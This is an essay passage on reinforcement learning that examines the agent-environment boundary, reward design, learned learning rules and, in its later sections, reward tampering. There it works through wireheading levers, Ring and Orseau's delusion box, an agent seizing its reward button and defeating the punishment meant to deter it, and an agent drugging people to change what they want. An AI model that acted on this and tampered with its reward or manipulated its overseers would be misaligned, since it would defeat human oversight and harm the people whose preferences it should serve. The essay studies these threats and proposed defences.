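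When they hid the worm again, they compared the bird with an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked and used that memory to plan. Over 200,000 steps, that agent ate 0.115 worms per step, and the bird with the best reward function ate 0.075, or about 65% as many. The bird rewarded only for eating ate fewer than two worms in the whole run. A well-chosen reward therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

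Another limitation required a different reward. In the "Dark Room" environment, two neighbouring dark squares in the middle of the grid look identical to the agent. An agent rewarded only for eating keeps entering them and coming out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side, and it eats only 0.014 worms per step. The best reward function penalises the agent for entering places where its model makes errors, so it learns to take the longer route around the dark squares. It eats 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0903 for the best agent that avoids them.

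Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that an agent with no limitations would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. They don't prove this, but the planning experiment is consistent with it. If they are right, much of what we call intrinsic motivation exists because animals have short lives, small memories and imperfect models.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* points out that the original work's exhaustive search over candidate reward functions does not scale. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjust the reward function in small steps during the agent's lifetime, using its experience and knowledge of how the agent works. The outer search then no longer needs thousands of complete lifetimes.

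A similar search might happen in a brain. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) discusses theories in which patterns of neural activity copy themselves, vary and compete within one lifetime, and suggests that these patterns could encode reward functions. The mechanisms are hypothetical, but they would put the outer search inside the organism, along with the critic. The RL agent would still receive only the resulting reward signal.

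### "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues define the agent as only the entity that makes decisions, which is narrower than everyday usage. The agent's body, if it has one, is therefore part of the environment. The agent selects each action based on its history of observations and actions. Reward is a special observation, a single number that the environment emits at each step. This agent is the same as the RL agent in the redrawn loop, except that there is no box around the organism.

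*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, also counts reward as part of what the agent perceives. In their view, a researcher who wants to test an agent in any given way therefore only has to specify the environment.

*Reward is enough* hypothesises that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that gets reward for satisfying its hunger has to recognise good nuts, collect them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. Perception, movement, planning, memory and social intelligence all follow from that one goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes this claim about what pursuing reward can produce from Sutton's older "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

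On this view, the origin of the reward signal matters little. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might need to classify pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. The world is complicated enough that pursuing even a pointless goal well takes a wide range of abilities. Silver and Sutton repeated the argument in 2025, writing that a single reward signal, "optimised with great effectiveness", may be enough for broadly capable intelligence (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

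The pebble argument is compatible with the Foraging experiment, even though changing the reward function in that experiment raised the number of worms from 1 to 409. The two papers measure different things. The pebble collector would be intelligent, but it would score badly on any fitness function that counted worms or children. The pebble argument also assumes an agent that is very good at maximising reward. The Foraging bird is not, and Sorg and colleagues found that the choice of reward matters most for agents with intermediate limitations. However, the pebble argument is little help in deciding what to reward in a weak learner, and no help in deciding what a strong one should want.

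Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one of many possible reward signals, and evolution as maximising it through mutation and selection. Evolution may explain how natural intelligence is set up at birth, and learning from an intrinsic reward signal may explain how it develops afterwards in ways that serve fitness. This resembles the two nested searches of the optimal reward framework, except that fitness itself counts as a reward.

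They also say that their problem accounts for computational limits. The agent has a limited memory or number of neurons, and the environment keeps changing while it decides. If an animal spends too long deciding whether to run from a lion, the lion attacks. This is more realistic than a model such as AIXI, which has unlimited time to think. But the problem imposes these limits from outside the agent, by restricting which decision functions it can use. The environment's dynamics include the lion but not the neurons that take too long to decide. In the formal problem, the lion can reduce the agent's future reward but cannot damage the function that selects its actions.

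### Replies to the hypothesis

Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that maximising reward does not explain many of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list, including knowledge, perception, language and imitation. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object more specifically in the title of their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, that intelligence needs more than a single-number reward.

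Hamidi and Deacon develop an objection of this second kind for living things. They accept that an organism can combine several needs, such as food and warmth, into one reward, but object that many needs are limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise. Suppose an animal can feed at a safe patch that provides one unit of food a day, or at a dangerous one that provides three but carries a 20% risk of injury. It wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk to 10% or less. Its best plan is to use each patch half the time, which provides an average of two units a day.

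Subtracting a penalty for risk doesn't turn this goal into a single reward, because no penalty singles out the plan the animal needs. If the penalty for certain injury is less than 10, the dangerous patch is always better, and the animal breaks its limit. If it is more than 10, the safe patch is always better, and the animal gets only one unit a day. At exactly 10, the patches are equally good, so the animal has no reason to prefer an even mix to any other.

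This is a serious objection to treating every goal as a single sum of rewards, but it has less bearing on the agent's place in the world. An agent that received separate numbers for food, risk and warmth would have more input channels, but it would still receive them from the other side of an interface.

### Reward as a physical process

In the redrawn loop, an arrow labelled "Reward Signals" runs from the critic to the RL agent. In an animal, both are made of cells, and the arrow stands for some of the chemical and electrical activity between them. No law of physics distinguishes this activity from anything else that happens in the brain. The signal can weaken, arrive late or fail, and other processes can interfere with it.

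A single reward value may be a modeller's summary of many separate signals. Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence on the brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. Individual cells appear to signal different prediction errors, each about a particular feature of what happened.

In the dualistic set-up of *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent and environment can observe each other only through the interface, but people are not limited in this way. A neuroscientist can see her own reward system's activity on a brain scan, so she can learn about her critic by observing it as she would anything else, and not only through the rewards it produces. She might also find a way to alter it, which raises the problem of tampering.

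A physical account must also describe what the reward signal does when it arrives. *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the standard view that the agent tries to maximise it. The argument covers agents that learn by policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. An agent rewarded in training for eating pizza might come to seek reward, in which case it would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. But it might equally come to seek pizza. Reward would have shaped its policy in either case, so that fact doesn't settle what the agent seeks.

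de Font Reaulx also separates these two roles. On his "evidentialist" view, a reward signal is evidence about some more basic value that the mind represents, and that value, not the signal, is what the mind tries to obtain.

If these accounts are right, a reward signal mainly serves to change the learner. An animal eats, its critic responds, and connections between its neurons grow stronger or weaker. A model of this sequence has to include the connections, because they are what changes. The function p(s′, r | s, a) covers the sequence only up to when the reward arrives.

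### Should the agent compute its own reward?

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objects to the standard picture on different grounds, arguing that reward should be computed in the agent, not the environment. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a 2025 blog post, takes up his objection and adds that the usual remedy, defining intrinsic reward as surprise or prediction error, is too simple to explain human curiosity.

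The objection has some intuitive force because events have no value in themselves. If an apple falls between a hungry deer and a cat, both animals see the same event, but only the deer has anything to gain. The difference is in the animals, so it seems odd to describe the environment as sending the deer a reward.

The redrawn loop already accommodates most of this by placing the critic inside the deer and treating the apple as only a stimulus. The remaining dispute is whether the critic also belongs inside the part of the deer that learns and decides. Sutton and Barto's rule forbids this, because the agent could then change its reward at will. Sutton gives another reason to keep the critic and the learner apart when he proposes a common model of decision making that contains nothing specific to any organism. A taste for apples is specific to some organisms, so if it is in the critic, the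 same model of learning can serve both the deer and the cat.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) examines what can go wrong when an agent's behaviour influences its own reward function. Suppose a household robot does not know whether it should cook or clean, and adopts the goal given by the first person it asks. It expects a total reward of 10 if its goal is to cook and 4 if its goal is to clean. If it knows that one resident always says "cook" and the other always says "clean", it maximizes its expected reward by asking the first, regardless of what the household needs. The paper proposes making the reward function depend on a fact about the environment that the agent's policy cannot affect. The residents' answers are then evidence about what the household needs, and the robot gains nothing by choosing whom to ask.

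This is a problem for Goldberg's proposal if the deciding part of the agent can influence the part that computes reward. A designer could prevent that influence by putting the reward computation inside the agent but out of reach of its decisions. The agent would then have a part that decides and a part that evaluates, with a fixed channel between them, which is the same boundary as before.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "agent". Barto, Singh and Lewis themselves describe work on intrinsic motivation as using reward signals "generated by the agent itself". That contradicts the redrawn loop if "agent" means the RL agent, but not if it means the whole organism. Goldberg's claim is plainly true of the organism, but whether it is true of the RL agent depends on where we choose to draw the line between agent and environment. Either choice leaves the learning rule outside the modelled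 environment.

### Grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton return to the source of reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They consider AI systems that learn from people's judgements, for example when an expert rates a plan before anyone has tried it. Such a system can't easily discover strategies that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton therefore recommend "grounded" rewards, which they define as "signals that arise from the environment itself" (quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025)).

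People are part of the agent's environment, so they can still supply these signals. A user might report whether a cake tasted good, how tired they feel after exercise or how much their head hurts. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it gives a judgement in advance, while someone who eats the cake reports a consequence. When the reward depends on the eater's sense of taste, part of the critic is in effect inside the eater's body, and the agent's own body, if it has one, may play no part.

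Silver and Sutton also suggest that a neural network could combine many such signals into one reward, and that user feedback could adjust how it combines them. This is again a search for a reward function, with user satisfaction as the measure of fitness. TechTalks describes such agents as able to design their own reward signals. That would bring them closer to Goldberg's picture, although the user feedback would still come from outside the agent.

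*Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that people learn a great deal from what others tell them, and that an account centred on reward leaves this out. But Silver and Sutton's "environment" already includes those other people. Their words could reach the agent as observations, and they would pass through the agent-environment interface whether they arrived as observations or as rewards.

### The learner in the equation

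Homeostatic theories, such as Yoshida and colleagues' account of drives, derive reward from the body's needs. Hamidi and Deacon point out that these theories rely on evolution to explain where the body's ideal state comes from. But evolution requires things that can copy themselves with variations, and their origin also needs an explanation. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that evolution alone can't provide a theory of what an agent is, and they look for one in the thermodynamics of the origin of life.

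None of these histories changes the RL agent's problem, just as the critic's location didn't change the hungry animal's. If evolution and a programmer produced the same reward function, identical learners in identical environments would learn the same policy from it, given the same random events.

The optimal reward framework comes closest to taking the learner into account, because its equation includes the agent A. In the Boxes experiment, the outer search compared step sizes for Q-learning as well as reward functions, since both affect how much an agent eats. But only the outer search had access to the step size. None of the agent's six observations included how quickly it was learning, and none of its six actions could change that.

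## Why the learning algorithm and its computation stay outside the model

The step size is one of the quantities that the Boxes agent uses but its simulated world does not contain. Singh and colleagues described both of their 2010 agents in enough detail for us to sort each quantity by whether it belongs to the state of the agent's world.

### Two agents taken apart

The Boxes agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every combination of an observation and an action. The grid has 36 squares, hunger has two values, each of the two boxes has three values, and the agent's square may or may not have food. There are therefore at most 36 × 2 × 9 × 2 = 1,296 observations and, with six actions, at most 7,776 entries. The agent also has a step size, which sets how far each experience moves an estimate, and an exploration rate, which is the probability that it acts at random.

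The Foraging bird instead counts how often it has taken action a in state s, n(s, a), and how often state s′ followed, n(s, a, s′). It estimates the probability of s′ as n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a). Until it has tried an action, it assumes that the action changes nothing. The bird has 36 possible observations and five actions, which makes 180 pairs and up to 6,480 transitions to count.

| Quantity | Agent | Part of the modelled environment's state? |
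|---|---|---|
| Position and hunger | Both | Yes |
| Box status, food on the agent's square | Boxes | Yes |
| Location of the worm | Foraging | Yes, but hidden until the bird reaches it |
| Steps since the bird last took each action in each state | Foraging | Borderline |
| Q-table | Boxes | No |
| Transition counts | Foraging | No |
| Step size and exploration rate | Boxes | No |
| Discount factor | Both | No |
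| Planning loop | Foraging | No |

Singh and colleagues stress that the discount factor is "an agent parameter" and has no effect on how they calculate fitness. Other researchers, such as Zhang and Xie (2024) in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, count it as part of the problem and define an MDP by its states, actions, transitions, reward function and discount factor. Under either convention, the discount factor is not part of the state, because nothing that happens in the grid can change it.

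The planning loop takes more computation than anything else on the list. At every step, the bird sets all 180 values to zero and recalculates them in repeated sweeps until the largest change is very small. With a discount factor of 0.99, the changes may shrink by only 1% per sweep. At that rate, if the first sweep changes a value by 1 and the bird stops when changes fall below 0.001, it needs nearly 700 sweeps, or about 124,000 calculations, to choose one movement, and more than a billion calculations over a lifetime of 10,000 steps.

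The bird's planning takes no time in the grid. One step passes whether the bird plans for 700 sweeps or moves at random, and the worm stays where it is in the meantime, so the bird can't lose a worm by planning for too long. Planning this thoroughly made the experiment simpler, because every fitness-based reward function then produces the same behaviour and Singh and colleagues had to test only one.

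### A memory on the environment's side

The borderline entry in the table is the count c, which the internal environment keeps for the critic. It requires 180 timers, one for each state-action pair. At each step, the timer for the pair the bird just used restarts and the others advance by one.

If we add the timers to the state, the reward is again a fixed function of state and action. But the bird's own model of the world leaves out the timers, and its planning equation uses the rewards as they are at the current step, as if the timers had stopped.

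The timers record the agent's own behaviour, yet they are on the environment's side of the interface. The counts n(s, a) cover the same 180 pairs and also change after every action, but they belong to the RL agent. A robot could store both in the same memory chip. They differ only in that the critic reads the timers and the planner reads the counts.

Barto assigns memories, beliefs and knowledge to the internal environment. Read broadly, these could include the bird's counts and the Boxes agent's Q-table, which would put the learner's memory on the environment's side of the interface.

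Singh and colleagues' remark that the agent is "part of its environment" is correct from the point of view of the search for reward functions, which they were describing. The search tries a reward function and receives a fitness score, and its environment is everything that affects the score, including the bird's faulty model. This doesn't put the bird in its own environment, so the remark doesn't support the reading above.

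### Putting the learner into the state

Suppose the learner's memory were part of the state. Let θ stand for everything the learner remembers, such as the Q-table or the transition counts. The agent chooses an action by the rule a = π(s, θ). After receiving a reward r, it updates its memory by a learning rule, θ′ = u(θ, s, r). Q-learning's rule also uses the action and the next state, but this doesn't affect the argument.

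In the standard model, the state is s alone. Suppose we make it the pair (s, θ). The pair determines the decision, the decision determines the probabilities of s′ and r, and r determines θ′. Substituting π(s, θ) for a gives

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ) = Σ p(s′, r | s, π(s, θ))

where the sum runs over the reward signals r for which u(θ, s, r) = θ′.

The left-hand side no longer contains an action, so the process is a Markov chain, meaning that the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. We can still calculate the expected return from any pair (s, θ), but there are no actions to maximize over in the Bellman equation.

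The hungry animal from earlier shows what is missing. It moves each estimate halfway towards its target, and eats if eating and resting look equally good. We can write its situation as its state followed by its estimates for eating, resting and being sated. Each situation has exactly one successor. The animal starts at (hungry; 0, 0, 0), then goes to (sated; 0.5, 0, 0), then (hungry; 0.5, 0, 0.225), then (sated; 0.85, 0, 0.225).

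In the original model, if the animal rested at (hungry; 0.5, 0, 0.225), it would get a reward signal of 0 and stay hungry. The closed process does not define what would happen, because the probability of resting there is zero, which makes the probability of any outcome given resting 0/0, as it was for the five-dollar bill in Demski and Garrabrant's example. An animal at (hungry; 0.5, 0.6, 0.225) would rest, but it has a different memory.

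Random exploration would remove the 0/0. If the animal rested 5% of the time regardless of its estimates, the outcomes of resting would have well-defined probabilities. But the 5% would be a fixed part of the transition rule, so there would still be nothing to choose.

Zhang and Xie use the same construction to analyse Q-learning with a constant step size. The Q-table forms a Markov chain only when combined with the latest transition, because each update depends on both. Zhang and Xie prove that, if the step size is small enough, this chain converges to the same long-run distribution whatever the table contained at the start.

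In their setting, a fixed policy generates the data and ignores the table, so learning never affects what happens to the learner. The Boxes agent uses its table to choose actions, but its state and table still form a Markov chain because together they determine the probability of each action. Singh and colleagues also kept the step size constant. If it had shrunk over time, θ would have had to include the number of steps taken.

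To get a decision back, we could let something choose the step size, b, at every step. The pair (s, θ) would then be the state of an ordinary MDP with b as its action. But if this chooser learns, it has its own memory, φ, which is not part of (s, θ). If we add φ to the state, the process once again has no decision in it. Each time we restore the decision by adding a learner, that learner's memory is outside the state.

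Fixing the policy in any MDP produces a Markov chain, even if the agent never learns, so one could object that the argument proves too much. This does limit its conclusion. The closed process is a good description of an agent that is part of a larger system, so the argument doesn't rule out a mathematics of embedded agents. The difficulty is specific to decision problems, because an MDP poses a problem for an agent by leaving its decisions open and so can't also contain everything that determines them.

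However, an MDP can contain another learner. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes teams in which every update to one learner's policy changes the situations and rewards its teammate encounters, and the teammate's updates then change the first learner's experience. Each learner's environment includes its teammate's memory but not the learner's own.

The broad reading of Barto's list leads to the same result. If the Q-table belongs to the internal environment, the RL agent keeps only its choice rule. Either that rule is fixed and the agent has nothing left to decide, or it changes with experience and the agent needs another memory to record the changes.

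### Optimising from outside

A designer can still improve the closed process. Its behaviour depends on the choice rule, the learning rule, the initial memory and the reward function, and a designer can try different versions of each. The Boxes search varied reward functions, step sizes and exploration rates. The designer can find out what a different setting would do by changing it and running the simulation again.

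This reply is correct, and it is often all engineers need. But the optimiser is now the designer, who is outside the simulation just as Alexei is outside his video game. The designer supplies an input, reads a score, and stores the scores of past candidates where no agent in the grid can reach them.

Emmy can't live her life again with a different learning rule. A ranking of designs also doesn't determine what an existing agent should do with the memory it already has.

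### Agents that observe or adjust themselves

Barto allows an RL agent to adjust "a processing parameter" as one of its decisions. Suppose the Boxes agent could choose between two step sizes whenever it acts. We would add the current step size to the state and make two versions of each action, so the Q-table would grow from 7,776 entries to 31,104. The step size would then be part of the modelled environment, but the larger table and the rule for updating it would stay outside the model.

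The agent would also have no good basis for choosing a step size. The step size affects only θ, not the next state of the grid or the next reward signal, so the two step sizes have the same value in every state of the modelled environment. Learning faster may help the agent eat more, but it does so through θ, which the state omits.

An agent that uses a lookup table can't also observe θ, because the table would need an entry for each of its own possible contents. A table with n entries that each take just two values has 2ⁿ possible contents, which is always more than n. Even if the Boxes agent rounded all its estimates to "high" or "low", the number of possible tables would have 2,341 digits. A neural network with a separate weight for each input has a similar problem, because it would need at least one weight for every weight it observed, plus more weights to produce an output.

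Other designs avoid this limit. A network can use the same weights for many inputs, and a program can refer to its own complete source code by quining, a technique Demski and Garrabrant use in one of their examples. Full self-knowledge is therefore possible in principle. But an agent that knows its choice rule and everything the rule depends on may be able to work out what it will do, and it then faces the 0/0 again.

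Partial self-knowledge is easier to build and may be very useful. A robot that monitors its own learning speed could detect that something is wrong. The state then includes the parameters it observes but not the rest of its memory.

### Learning rules that are learned

An agent might also learn its whole learning rule. Researchers have automated this in stages, and Singh co-authored two of the main papers.

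The simplest methods adjust one part of the rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes "meta-gradient" methods, which calculate how a small change to the learning rule would have affected the updated agent. Researchers have used them to learn discount factors and intrinsic rewards, among other things.

A learner with one parameter, θ, shows how this works. Suppose θ is 0 and an update adds 2α to it, where α is the step size. If α is 0.1, θ becomes 0.2. If performance is −(θ − 1)², the best value of θ is 1, so the update was too small. The derivative of performance with respect to α is −2 × (0.2 − 1) × 2 = 3.2, so an outer loop with a step size of 0.05 would raise α by 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.16, from 0.1 to 0.26. The agent has now learned its own step size, but it has not learned the outer loop's step size of 0.05.

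In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) went further and tried to discover entire update rules from data. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) later produced DiscoRL, a learning rule encoded in a neural network called the meta-network. The meta-network starts with random weights. Many agents, each in its own environment, use it to update their policies and predictions. An outer loop measures how well they do and uses a meta-gradient to improve the meta-network. The resulting rule matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including games not used to discover it.

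Discovering a learning rule, as DiscoRL does, doesn't bring the rule into the modelled environment. Gaspard (2026) explains in *GREMLIN* that the released DiscoRL rule stays fixed while new agents learn with it. For those agents, it is as unchangeable as Q-learning. The rule does change during discovery, but the outer loop changes it from outside the games. People choose the games, the method for calculating the meta-gradient and the length of each agent's lifetime, which ranged from 20 million to 200 million steps in DiscoRL.

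Gaspard followed the same procedure with sixteen games generated by random neural networks. He set the optimiser, the lifetimes and the composition of each training batch by hand, and discovery took about 616 GPU hours. Agents using the finished rule did better than agents using the untrained rule on all 26 games tested, but worse on most of them than DQN, a hand-designed version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of the table.

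Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, used language models to write learning rules as program code. They define a rule as a function that takes the policy's parameters, any extra memory and the accumulated experience, and returns a change to the parameters. This function is essentially the u of the closed-process argument. They prohibited familiar mechanisms such as Q-learning's bootstrapped targets, so that the search had to find something new. Each candidate rule trained agents in five environments, with five runs in each. After further tuning, the best rules were competitive with established algorithms. They kept the policy's architecture, optimiser, training loop, environments and fitness measure fixed.

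Researchers can also search over outer loops. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several methods and recommends, for example, using language models in more of them. The researchers making the comparison are then a further outer loop.

An outer loop can also run during a single agent's lifetime, as in some meta-gradient methods. The agent then changes its own learning rule as it learns. Its memory, which consists of θ and the rule's parameters, is outside the state s, and so is the procedure that updates the rule.

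### Size and material

Two of Demski and Garrabrant's four features of an embedded agent are that it is smaller than its environment and made of parts similar to the environment's. The 2010 agents have neither feature. In Boxes, 11 bits can specify any of the 1,296 observations and three more can record which of the six layouts the grid has, while the agent's memory holds up to 7,776 numbers. In Foraging, the bird's position, the worm's location and hunger have at most 54 combinations, but the bird may need thousands of counts to describe them.

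A learner that is smaller than its environment might still not be embedded in it. Alexei could be too forgetful to remember his video game and still be outside it. Emmy is smaller than her world because she is one part of it. In reinforcement learning, a designer usually limits an agent's memory directly, regardless of how much room the environment has.

The grid in Boxes consists of positions, box statuses, food and hunger. These cannot be arranged into a Q-table, so the grid could not contain a second copy of the agent. On the computer that runs the experiment, the status of a box and the entries of the Q-table are both patterns of bits, and a programming error could overwrite either. The function p(s′, r | s, a) leaves out the fact that the physical agent and its simulated world consist of the same parts.

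The internal environment brings the model a little closer to biology. Hunger, muscles, the critic and the learner all depend on cells. But the model represents hunger as a variable in the state and learning as an algorithm outside the state, so it leaves out this shared dependence.

### Charging for computation

Recent work has made one fact about the learner part of the problem, namely that running it uses resources. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a controller that keeps a solar panel pointed at the sun. The controller uses some of the electricity the panel generates, so its reward should be the energy collected minus the energy it uses for computing.

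They tested this idea on Atari games. A standard DQN agent makes 12 decisions per second. Their agent chooses both an action and how long to repeat it, so it can make as few as 1.5 decisions per second. They subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each decision. For each game, this penalty is the average reward per decision of a fully trained DQN agent.

Their agent scored higher than DQN on 75% of 46 games when both made the same total number of decisions in training. It averaged 3.6 decisions per second, less than a third of DQN's rate. In Breakout, it made more decisions as the ball sped up and fewer when the ball was trapped behind the wall of blocks. When Orenstein and colleagues increased the penalty for each decision, the agents made fewer decisions.

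A similar penalty would change the Foraging bird's problem. At 0.0001 per sweep, the penalty for 700 sweeps would be 0.07 per step. Even with the best reward function, the bird eats only about 0.04 worms per step, so if each worm were worth 1, the penalty for planning would exceed the gain from eating.

In the Atari experiments, however, computation is penalized but takes no game time, because the game pauses while the network calculates. The designers also set the penalty, the available durations and the learning rule. The agent's estimates of when a decision is worth the penalty are part of θ, which remains outside the state.

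Deciding whether to compute also requires computation. Orenstein and colleagues trace the idea of choosing computations by their expected utility to Russell and Wefald in 1991. They advise designers of agents with more control over their computing to ensure that this control takes much less computation than an ordinary decision, and to account for that computation if it is not negligible. This limits how much computation the regress adds, but the process that makes the choice still has to run somewhere.

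*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines a system's "grasp" as its performance across different work budgets, with a fixed allowance of outside information. To compare systems this way, we have to decide what belongs to each one. For example, a controller program may write prompts for a language model and check its answers. The controller's work counts if the system includes both, but if the system is the model alone, the prompts are simply input.

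The redrawn loop leaves the same choice. Advancing the Foraging bird's 180 timers is work for the organism but not for the RL agent, while planning is work for both. Sunehag's approach allows this work to be counted, but whoever makes the comparison chooses the boundary and the budget.

*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) comes closest to including the learner in the model. The agent's internal state contains its memory, world model and policy parameters θ. Some of its actions affect only the agent itself, for example by changing how much it can observe or compute. The objective rewards the agent for improving its predictions and penalizes it for observing, acting, computing and storing memories.

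Csaky calls the agent "embedded", but the objective is still a function of the policy and of the operator that updates the internal state, so something outside the process has to choose both. The equations also separate the agent's internal state from the environment's state. The environment's next state depends on its current state and the agent's external action, while the agent's next internal state depends on its previous internal state, its actions and its observations. Heat, damage or a power cut could therefore change θ only through the agent's observations.

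## What happens when actions reach the critic, the learner or the channels

So far the hungry animal could only eat or rest. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, eating whenever it was hungry gave it a return of 5.26 from the hungry state and 4.74 from the sated state. Real animals and robots can also take actions that change their own critic, learning machinery, senses or limbs. We can add such actions to the example one at a time and compare the value the Bellman equation gives each one with what would really happen.

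### A lever wired to the critic

Suppose that the animal, when hungry, can also press a lever that stimulates its critic. The critic then sends a reward signal of 1, and the animal stays hungry. A sated animal still gets 0 and becomes hungry at the next step, whatever it does. The equation for the hungry state now has three options:

V(hungry) = the largest of 1 + 0.9 × V(sated), for eating; 0.9 × V(hungry), for resting; and 1 + 0.9 × V(hungry), for pressing the lever

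Pressing the lever at every step gives a reward of 1 per step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Eating at every opportunity is worth only 5.26, because the animal gets no reward while it is sated. Eating once and then returning to the lever is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, which is still less than 10, so the best policy is never to eat again.

The function p(s′, r | s, a) still correctly describes an action that changes the critic's output, because the critic is part of the environment. Ordinary Q-learning will also learn to press the lever. For example, if an animal has fully learned the value of eating, has never touched the lever, and moves an estimate halfway towards its target at each update, four accidental presses raise the lever's estimate from 0 to 2.87, 4.30, 5.02 and then 5.38, which is more than the 5.26 for eating. From then on the animal presses the lever on purpose, and the estimate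 climbs towards 10.

The stimulation can be weaker than a meal and still make the lever the better choice, as long as its signal is above 0.53 per step. The body's need for food can keep the animal away from the lever, but only if the model includes the danger of starving. Suppose each step at the lever carries some chance of starving to death, after which there is no more reward. The lever then beats eating only if that chance is below 10%.

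Animals behave somewhat like this. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that animals with no unmet needs will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain. They treat this as evidence against Hull's drive theory, because the stimulation satisfies no bodily need and its appeal does not come from an earlier association with food.

The redrawn loop fits this experiment better than the standard picture does, because it places the critic inside the body, where an electrode can reach it. But the electrode adds a path that the figure doesn't show. The animal's muscles press a lever in the external environment, and the current goes to the brain's reward system without passing through the senses. The RL agent still receives a state and a reward signal.

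"Wireheading" is the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy examines the corresponding problem in machines and considers it unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability.

Sutton and Barto put the critic outside the agent so that the agent could not set its own reward at will. The lever shows that drawing the line there doesn't prevent this. The line marks which component computes the reward signal, but whether the agent's decisions can affect that component depends on the physical world. This is true whether the critic is a circuit in the brain or a trainer whose button the animal learns to press.

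### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study a more general kind of tampering. Their agents resemble AIXI, but each can program a "delusion box", a device that alters observations as they pass from the environment to the agent. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

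The agent does not know at first that the box exists. Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the box once it believes the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the reward per step it expects without the box. The hungry animal averages 0.5 per step, so by this formula it would use the box by the time it was about 67% sure the box existed. For an agent that averaged 0.9, the threshold would be about 91%.

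They compare the reinforcement-learning agent with three others. A goal-seeking agent uses the box to produce the pattern of observations that is its goal. A prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its observations easy to predict. Both blind themselves to the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only the reward. A knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing about the world from observations it made up.

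### The reward button inside the agent

Demski and Garrabrant consider an arrangement very close to the redrawn loop, though for a different purpose. They imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. A capable enough AIXI would try to take control of the button, because controlling it yields more reward than working out what the programmers want.

The programmers could respond by building the button into the agent, as a sealed box that issues rewards according to what is happening. The box might even be intelligent enough to work out what people would want to reward, and to punish any action aimed at modifying the box. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent that understands its situation will still have a motive to take over the box.

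The hungry animal shows why punishment is a weak defence. Suppose the critic gives a punishment P for the first press of the lever, but that press disables the critic's defences, so every later press earns a reward of 1. The first press is then worth 0.9 × 10 − P, or 9 − P, which is more than the 5.26 from eating whenever P is below 3.74. With γ at 0.99, eating is worth 50.25 and the first press 99 − P, so the punishment would have to be at least 48.75. The more an agent cares about the future, the larger the punishment has to be, and it has to come before the agent disables whatever delivers it.

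Demski and Garrabrant credit Daniel Dewey with a better design, the "observation-utility maximiser". An ordinary RL agent predicts how much reward the box will issue under each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction. Dewey's agent predicts what will happen under each plan and scores those predictions with the box as it is now. The current box therefore evaluates the plan to tamper with it, and gives that plan a low score.

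Suppose the animal's utility function in the example assigns 1 to every meal it eats while hungry. A lifetime at the lever includes no meals and scores 0, while a lifetime of eating scores 5.26. The animal therefore has no reason to press the lever, even if it knows that pressing it would produce a stream of 1s on its reward channel.

This repairs a problem that moving the critic around the diagram can't, but how much it repairs depends on what the utility function takes as input. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also has a fixed utility function, but that function takes only observations as input, so the agent fakes them. If the hungry animal's function counted feelings of fullness instead of meals, a drug that made it feel full would score as well as food. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes a related distinction between agents based on what they value. An agent that values its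 observations might build itself a perfect virtual reality, and one that values its internal states might put wires in its brain, but one that values the state of the environment has no reason to do either.

Someone also has to specify the utility function. Dewey proposes an agent that learns it, starting from a range of possible utility functions. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent considers every possible future and weights each one by how likely the agent can make it. The agent then scores each future with the utility functions that the evidence would support if that future happened.

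Demski and Garrabrant point out two difficulties for an agent that learns what people want. First, it has to identify people in the world correctly, and a recogniser that is only statistically good may lead back to wireheading. Second, even an agent that identifies them correctly might find it easier to change what they want, for example with a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking the drug. The agent would then be tampering with the people whose preferences the critic was meant to represent, rather than with the critic.

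### A blow to the learner

Now the lever is gone, and the animal can knock its head against a rock. The blow gives a reward signal of 0, and the animal is hungry at the next step. The blow also destroys the animal's policy and its ability to learn, so the animal only rests from then on.

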